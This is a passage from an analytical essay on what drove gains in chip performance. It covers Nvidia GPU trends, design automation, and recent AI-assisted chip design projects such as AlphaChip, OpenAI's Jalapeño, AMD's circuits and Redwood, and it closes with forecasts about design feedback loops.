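The size of Nvidia's gain also depends on what counts as an operation. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) object to adding up operations on numbers of different lengths. They fitted growth curves to 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025 and found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. That is about a 130-fold gain in a decade, while Dally's comparison gives a thousandfold gain. They used 32-bit speed for chips released before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, so the trend still includes one change of format.

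Speed on 64-bit numbers shows roughly how much the same line of chips gained without shorter number formats. On each year's fastest chip, that speed grew 41 per cent a year, doubling every two years, while speed on 16-bit numbers grew 69 per cent a year. The 64-bit figure probably understates general progress, because Nvidia gave less and less of the chip to 64-bit arithmetic. The newest chip in the data has so little 64-bit hardware that Del Sozzo et al. left it out of the 64-bit trend.

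Epoch AI, which covers several manufacturers, finds that 16-bit speed grew only 36 per cent a year because it counts the matrix units as a separate gain. For some other comparisons, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. By that measure, going from 32 bits to 8 gives a 4-fold gain instead of a 16-fold one, and the gain from the 2012 chip to the H100 is about 250-fold, or 125-fold without sparsity.

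Peak speed also hides the time that a chip spends waiting. *Defying Moore* asks how much faster a chip of about the same size would run AI programs if a fab made it at 3 nm instead of 12 nm. It treats a large language model as 64 per cent arithmetic, 26 per cent limited by how fast data arrives from memory, and 10 per cent limited by other delays. Arithmetic would run 14.5 times as fast, and the other delays would shrink by a factor of about 2.6, with memory no faster than before:

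speedup = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

Three node generations would conventionally give an eightfold gain. Amdahl's law applies here, because memory doesn't speed up and so limits the overall gain. The performance model predicted that one Nvidia generation would run a language model 2.3 times as fast as the one before, and the measured figure was 2.1. But it assumes that memory gains nothing from better manufacturing. Memory chips are also made in fabs, so the prediction probably understates how much manufacturing contributed.

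*Defying Moore* also argues that a specialised 12 nm design could outperform Nvidia's 7 nm and 5 nm chips. If so, designers had left a good deal of performance unused. Software had left some unused too, since Dally's slides show that two and a half years of software improvements made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists advanced packaging, which joins several dies into one system, as another source of recent gains.

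### Where design automation belongs

None of these studies reports the contribution of design automation separately. Fuchs and Wentzlaff list design tools under specialisation, but their method counts some of the gains from these tools as physical potential. They estimated missing transistor counts from a chip's area and process node, using a curve fitted to real chips, so the estimates include any increase in density that came from better design software.

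The method in Danowitz et al. also splits the benefit of software tools between process and architecture. Computational lithography counts as process because it lets a fab print smaller and faster gates, while synthesis and layout software counts as architecture because it lets a team finish a larger processor. Markov points out that each new technology changes the physics of the circuits and needs new design software, without which a new node would be of little use to a designer. He also notes that 50 to 80 per cent of the gates in a high-performance chip are repeaters, which only strengthen signals on long wires. A modern chip has too many of them to place by hand.

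Without automation, most of the gains would vanish, whichever category they fall under. If five people took a year to design the 4004, then at the same number of transistors per person, the H100's 80 billion transistors would take about 170 million people a year. Dally puts the actual effort of designing a new Nvidia chip at 3,000 person-years. But this calculation compares having the tools with having none. The feedback loop depends on the gain from somewhat better tools, or from running the same tools on faster computers, and that gain could be small even though the tools are indispensable.

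### Automated and hand-crafted circuits

Early automation made chips slower. David Chinnery and Kurt Keutzer of the University of California, Berkeley, compared automated chips with hand-crafted ones made on similar technology, first for speed and later for power, and found the automated chips well behind on both. Hand-crafted processors split their work into more steps, had better-placed parts and individually sized transistors, and used faster circuit styles that were too delicate for the tools. The software caused only part of the gap. Makers of hand-crafted processors also tested their chips and sold the fastest at higher speeds, while designers of automated chips usually assumed the slowest transistors the fab might deliver.

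Companies accepted the loss because it saved engineers' time. Horowitz, who was designing chips when the tools appeared, recalls that no chip designer would use them. The tools' customers were logic designers, who would otherwise have wired ready-made chips together on a circuit board. Even a poor automatically designed chip was much better than a board. The tools then improved until, in his words, they "killed off custom design". Intel's engineers accepted the same loss to save time on the control logic of the 486.

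Suppose that an automated circuit ran at half the speed of a hand-crafted one. Under Dennard's rule, each new node made gates 1.4 times as fast, so the automated circuit was about two nodes, or four to six years, behind. Automation was still worthwhile if drawing the circuit by hand would have taken longer than that or required engineers whom the company couldn't hire. The size of the gap also limited what better tools could add later. Closing it entirely over twenty years would have added 3.5 per cent a year to chip speed, at a time when single-processor speed was growing by 52 per cent a year.

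Improving a single tool can still be worthwhile. Markov cites a gate-sizing optimisation that cut power in Intel chips by 30 per cent. That is about as much as a new process node saves per transistor at a fixed voltage and clock speed.

### What the figures do to each explanation

The view that experiments in the fab set the pace is strongest for transistor counts. Danowitz and his co-authors found that the area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000 in the 25 years after the 386, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of 16,000. Shrinking accounts for about 86 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Larger chips account for most of the rest, and they also depended on the fab keeping defects down. Better circuit design could have added very little to Moore's law in its original sense of growth in transistor counts, except by helping the fab print smaller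 features.

Better design could have delivered at most half of the gain in the speed of general-purpose processors. The end of Dennard scaling then removed much of the gain from better manufacturing processes, which fits the small factors Dally lists for process improvements.

AI chips are evidence against the view that progress in computing depended only on the fab. Even if the fab gets credit for every extra transistor, about half of Nvidia's gain came from other sources. Most of that half came from the decisions to use shorter numbers and build matrix instructions. This fits the view that human designers were the bottleneck, since people had to realize that neural networks would tolerate such imprecise arithmetic. But they learned this by training networks on earlier chips, so there was a feedback loop here too, through the chips' users.

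The evidence that difficulty rose is mixed. Design gains often stop soon after they start, as the Bitcoin chips show, and Dally said that moving from 32 bits to 16 was "really easy" but that going below 4 would be harder. Yet the overall pace held up because engineers kept finding new sources of gains, which a difficulty exponent estimated from transistor counts leaves out.

Part of the gain per chip came from customers spending more on each chip. Del Sozzo and his co-authors found that the launch price of Nvidia's fastest chips rose by about 23 per cent a year and their power consumption by nearly 9 per cent. After adjusting for price, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by about 37 per cent a year, roughly half the headline rate. The figures give little evidence on whether simulation and checking used up the added computing power, because none of the studies records how much computing a design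 needed.

### A study that would separate the contributions

Researchers could get the missing numbers by taking an old and a new processor, both written in a hardware description language, and running each through old and new design software for both an old and a new manufacturing process. This would give estimates of speed, power and area for eight combinations. Averaging the effect of each change over the six possible orders of making the three changes would then show how much process, architecture and tools each contributed. The researchers would also have to record the engineers' hours, because a tool that produces the same circuit in half the time has no effect on speed, power or area.

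Some combinations would not work at first. Old software lacks the rules for a new process, and a large new processor may not fit on a chip made with an old process, so the researchers would have to cut designs down and report how they did it. Licences for design software also commonly forbid publishing comparisons. A chip company with its own archive of designs and tools could run the study privately, and it would need new masks only for the few combinations it wanted to check in silicon.

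## Whether faster design would have raised the pace

Yudkowsky could only guess how Intel's engineers would have done with computers from the future, because nobody can rerun the years from 1971 to 2014 with better design software. Since about 2020, though, several companies have used AI systems for parts of chip design, and these systems do months of work in hours or weeks. These cases are the closest we have to an experiment on the feedback loop, but they lack a control because no company designed the same chip both with and without the AI system.

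### AlphaChip

Floorplanning is the step in which engineers decide where the large blocks of a circuit go, mainly its memories. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to do this by trial and error. It placed the blocks one at a time, and a simpler program filled in the small cells. The system then received a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. After practising on earlier designs, it produced floorplans for Google's AI chips, the TPUs, in under six hours, compared with months for the engineers. The team reported that these floorplans were as good as or better than the engineers' own in power, speed and area.

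The comparison started a long dispute. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method on public circuits and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, the technique Intel had borrowed from Berkeley in the 1980s, often did better. Igor Markov, by then at Synopsys, argued that the original results had not held up. Google replied that Kahng's group had not trained the method on earlier designs first and had used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper and published an addendum in 2024 instead of retracting it. Google has manufactured several generations of TPUs with AlphaChip's floorplans, so they were good enough to use, but other software might have done as well.

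The dispute matters less to the pace of chip progress than it seems. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, an investor's page about the company Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded, says that AlphaChip cut floorplanning from months to hours and that designing a whole chip takes two to three years. If floorplanning delayed a 30-month project by three months, removing that delay would make the design only 1.11 times as fast.

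### Jalapeño's nine months and sixteen months

OpenAI did the core design of Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, with some help from the chip maker Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, it said the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was a record for advanced chips of this kind. In the summary at the top of the announcement, OpenAI instead wrote "from design to production", but it had only engineering samples then.

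*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a report by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, gives about 16 months, counted from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025. The nine-month count ends at the same tape-out, so it starts in about February 2025. That matches 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report, which says OpenAI began using its GPT-4o model on the design in early 2025. The two figures are therefore compatible, and the seven months between them presumably went on hiring people and deciding what to build. The SemiAnalysis report also gives a separate nine-month figure, for the time from tape-out to the first test results in August 2026.

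Designing such a chip from scratch typically takes a year and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Nine months would save about half of that time, as Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’*. Sixteen months would save between a ninth and a third. Tom's Hardware doesn't say whether the typical figure includes the time to assemble a team, so it is unclear which comparison is fairer.

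Fast projects also happened before AI models could help. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, the chip designer Reiner Pope guessed that Google's first TPU, developed around 2014, had taken a skeleton team a year to a year and a half. Google's engineers put it at 15 months, including installation in data centres. The first TPU was, however, a much simpler chip on an older process.

It is unclear how much of Jalapeño's speed came from AI. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) summarises an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a modest account of AI's contribution. It reports that engineers gave the models components they had already optimised, and the models searched for better versions, which saved weeks. If "weeks" means as many as eight, the design would have taken about 11 months without AI, which is still very fast. Tom's Hardware suggests that Broadcom also saved time by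 reusing much of its own circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, its practical design choices and a very able team.

The models' effect on circuit quality is better documented. They redesigned one multiplier to take about 15 per cent less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two, and they shrank an adder by about 15 per cent at the same speed. OpenAI estimated that the changes made the chip's vector unit about 13 per cent smaller and its matrix unit about 10 per cent smaller, and tests on finished chips confirmed the improvements. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported 8 per cent for the vector unit and 10 per cent for the matrix unit. The 13 per cent applies to the vector unit's standard cells, while the 8 per cent may cover more than those cells. All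 these percentages compare the AI versions with OpenAI's earlier ones.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three public language models. OpenAI ran the tests, with SemiAnalysis watching some of them in the laboratory, and divided the results by each chip's rated power. But Blackwell uses an older manufacturing process, and the power saved by moving forward one node at a fixed voltage and clock speed could account for a factor of about 1.4. SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia's newer Rubin, made on the same node as Jalapeño, is a fairer comparison, and by its figures Jalapeño still did more work per watt. These results are evidence of a good design, but they can't show what AI added, since people chose the architecture.

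### A year of progress on AMD's circuits

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a harder test, on circuits that AMD's engineers had spent years refining for the company's flagship graphics processors. OpenAI's models rewrote some of the register-transfer code and improved PPA (power, performance and area) by up to 14 per cent. OpenAI compared this to about a year of ordinary progress, achieved in under five months. Ferreira (2026) qualified that comparison with "allegedly" in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, and nobody outside the two companies can check how much progress a normal year would have brought.

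AMD put some of the new circuits into a chip it had recently sent for manufacture and others into the design files for future products. It also tested the method on an important block of its next flagship processor, where the gain was below 10 per cent. Another Chinese report, 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026), adds that the engineers used Synopsys tools to check that the rewritten circuits behaved as before. It also notes that a 14 per cent gain in PPA doesn't make a graphics processor 14 per cent faster. OpenAI has not said how the gain divides between power, speed and area, and AMD has not said which products will use the new circuits. The 14 per cent is the best result, so the average across a whole chip must be lower.

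### Redwood and other designs by AI agents

Redwood, from the start-up Architect Labs, is the most complete case of automated design. Two people wrote a high-level specification for a chip to run AI models in robots and drones. An AI system wrote everything below that level in under two weeks, including the register-transfer code, the tests, the formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip. *Redwood* (2026) reports 95 per cent coverage for every block. Coverage measures how much of the code and how many of the planned situations the tests exercised. When the architects changed the specification, the system had a new, checked version running within 48 hours.

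Redwood ran at 250 MHz on an AMD FPGA, a ready-made programmable chip, and Architect Labs used measurements from it to estimate how a version made on Samsung's 8 nm process would perform (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). The estimate was 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, with about 47 per cent less power. This compares an estimate for Redwood with a finished Nvidia product, and Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

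An FPGA lets a team skip laying out billions of transistors, making signals arrive on time at several gigahertz, and paying for masks. Architect Labs' 48 hours also exclude runs on the whole chip, because the design tools take too long, according to its press release in 半导体行业观察's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026). So when people and register-transfer code were no longer the slow part, simulation and checking became the slow part, as Jed's account of Intel would suggest. The Redwood paper also notes that design-software companies report up to tenfold gains in productivity while three-quarters of chip projects still run late.

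Other agents have taken smaller designs closer to manufacture. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person working evenings and weekends directed a group of AI agents that took a small verified system from an empty folder to tape-out in five weeks. The chip went on a shuttle, a manufacturing run in which many customers split the cost of the masks. *A3D* (2026) describes agents that drive a commercial design tool and turn scientific programs into hardware accelerators without human intervention. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research of this kind, cites two designs by a team called Verkor: a 1.5 GHz processor that can run Linux and an accelerator for AI models that an agent built in 80 hours.

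Established companies are moving in the same direction. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, reports a plan for a specialised model that operates Synopsys's design tools. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, would like to ask a model for a new graphics processor and go skiing for a couple of days while it works. He also described how far the company still is from that goal.

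| Case | What changed | Compared with | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Floorplans in under six hours | Months of engineers' work | Google's TPUs |
| Jalapeño | Units 8–13% smaller, weeks saved | OpenAI's own earlier versions | Finished 3 nm chips |
| AMD's circuits | Up to 14% better PPA in under five months | AMD's refined designs | Design files, some sent for manufacture |
| Redwood | Design and checking in under two weeks | No equivalent human project | FPGA, with 8 nm performance estimated |

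### From idea to volume production

Jalapeño is the only one of these chips with public dates from the first hiring to the planned volume production. In the table below, February 2025 is inferred from OpenAI's nine-month count, and May 2026 from the three months of laboratory work that Shan and colleagues report before August. The dates after August 2026 are plans.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Whether AI systems shorten it |
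|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a team and decide what to build | July 2024 – February 2025 | 7 | Hardly. People also wrote Redwood's specification |
| Design, check and lay out the chip | February – November 2025 | 9 | Yes, but less for whole-chip tool runs |
| Make masks, wafers and packages | November 2025 – May 2026 | 6 | Not directly |
| Test the first chips and write software | May – August 2026 | 3 | Yes, especially the software |
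| Correct the chip and qualify it for use | August – December 2026 | 4 | Partly |
| Raise output | 2027 | 12 | No |

The software work in the fourth row may shorten the wait for useful chips as much as faster circuit design does, because a chip without good software is of little use. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped the team bring three open-weight models (which anyone can download) to high performance within two months, although the chip's original production plan had not included them. For some parts of one of these models, the agent's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

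The fifth row includes another fabrication run. By August, a corrected version with about 25 per cent better performance per watt was already being made. Shan and colleagues expect output to rise gradually through 2027, with most of it coming at the end of the year. Peddie, in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, thinks the main constraints from here will be hardware supply and data-centre operations rather than design.

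### If design took no time

The whole cycle takes about 41 months, 16 before tape-out and 25 after. If better tools cut the work before tape-out to nothing, the whole cycle would be about 1.6 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The table gives the speedup for other design times, assuming the stages after tape-out would take as long as Jalapeño's.

| Time from start to tape-out | Speedup to first use (13 months after tape-out) | Speedup to full volume (25 months after tape-out) |
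|---|---|---|
| 9 months (OpenAI's count) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 16 months (SemiAnalysis' count) | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 21 months (middle of the typical range) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 30 months (middle of Sequoia's range) | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Instant design would at best cut the time to volume production by about half. The later stages could also shrink, since a wafer spends only a few months in the fab and much of the remaining time goes to packaging, testing and waiting for supplies. But AI systems that write circuits don't shorten those stages.

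A shorter cycle also needn't mean that new chips appear more often. OpenAI's second-generation chip is already well advanced and its third is under way, so new chips can appear more often than every 41 months. The length of the cycle matters more for the feedback loop, because a chip must exist before it can help to design its successor. Jalapeño will not run many of OpenAI's models until 2027, at least two years after GPT-4o, running on earlier chips, helped to design it.

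If instant design had brought every chip out two years sooner, transistor counts would have been one doubling ahead at every date, with 22 doublings by 2014 instead of 21, but they would still have doubled every two years. For most of the history of Moore's law, the gain would have been even smaller, because a finished design could not have been manufactured until the next process node was ready.

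### One-time gains and a higher growth rate

For something that doubles every two years, a 14 per cent improvement equals about four and a half months of progress. If AMD gets that improvement once, its chips move ahead by four and a half months and then improve at the old rate. If OpenAI's models could produce another 14 per cent every five months, the gains would compound to about 37 per cent a year, nearly as much as Moore's law delivered. Whether the gains compound like this depends on whether the second is as easy to get as the first.

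There are reasons to expect further savings to be harder to find. A multiplier needs some minimum amount of circuitry, so its area can't keep falling by 15 per cent indefinitely. On the Bitcoin chips that Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied, better design had added a factor of only 1.7 in all. But the models are improving too. GPT-4o found savings in a new design early in 2025, and by November 2026 OpenAI's models were finding them in circuits that AMD had refined for years. The circuits and their starting points differ, so the comparison is only a hint that better tools keep finding gains that earlier tools missed.

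Growth could also rise lastingly if software took over tasks that designers used to do. In the two-exponent model, this automation raises α, the strength of the feedback. In the earlier illustration, α is 0.1 and β is about 0.27. If α rose to 0.15 and nothing else changed, growth would eventually settle at about 46 per cent a year instead of 35, a doubling every 18 months. But the growth rate would take about 12 years to move halfway to its new value, so a real change in the feedback loop could be hard to see for a decade unless automation went much further.

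The results from AlphaChip, Jalapeño and the AMD work are so far consistent with a one-time gain, because each has reported one round of gains on a given design. Redwood is the best candidate for a more lasting gain. If a team can try a new architecture every two days instead of every few months, it can learn from many more designs, though only what can be tested on an FPGA. Architect Labs reports that a language model running on Redwood helped to improve the next version, and calls this an early step towards a system that improves itself. It has not published how much the model contributed.

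### What each explanation predicts for the next few nodes

TSMC's 1.4 nm process, planned for 2028, will be a poor test of how faster design affects manufacturing. If it takes as long to develop as the 2 nm process did, the company settled much of it before AI agents could contribute. The node after that, perhaps around 2030 or 2031, will be a better test. The table assumes that design becomes several times faster by then.

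| What held back the feedback loop | Prediction if design becomes much faster | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in the fab | Nodes still take two to three years, with more chips designed for each | Nodes come sooner without more test wafers or better process models |
| The end of Dennard scaling | More specialised circuits, with power still limiting general processors | Single processors speed up by 50 per cent a year again |
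| Simulation and checking | Bigger, better-tested chips from projects that take as long as before | Projects shrink greatly while whole-chip tool runs stay slow |
| Human designers | Projects keep getting shorter as agents take over more tasks | Agents do nearly all the work and projects take as long |
| Investment and markets | Node dates follow competition and customers' spending | Several rivals race with plenty of money and nodes still slip |
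| Rising difficulty | A burst of progress, then a slower pace unless research effort keeps growing | Progress keeps speeding up with constant research effort |

Tuomi holds that the pace was never steady, so he makes no such prediction, and either a speedup or a slowdown would be consistent with his view.

The fab and investment explanations both predict that the interval between nodes won't change, so faster design alone can't distinguish them, but stronger competition might. If Intel or Samsung caught up with TSMC and all three then shortened the interval, investment would have been the limit. If they spent as much as they could and the interval stayed near three years, fab experiments would be the more likely cause. The human-designer explanation is easier to test because it predicts that project times will fall within a few years, whatever happens in the fab. An industry survey like Siemens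 EDA's could show whether they do well before the 2030 node arrives.
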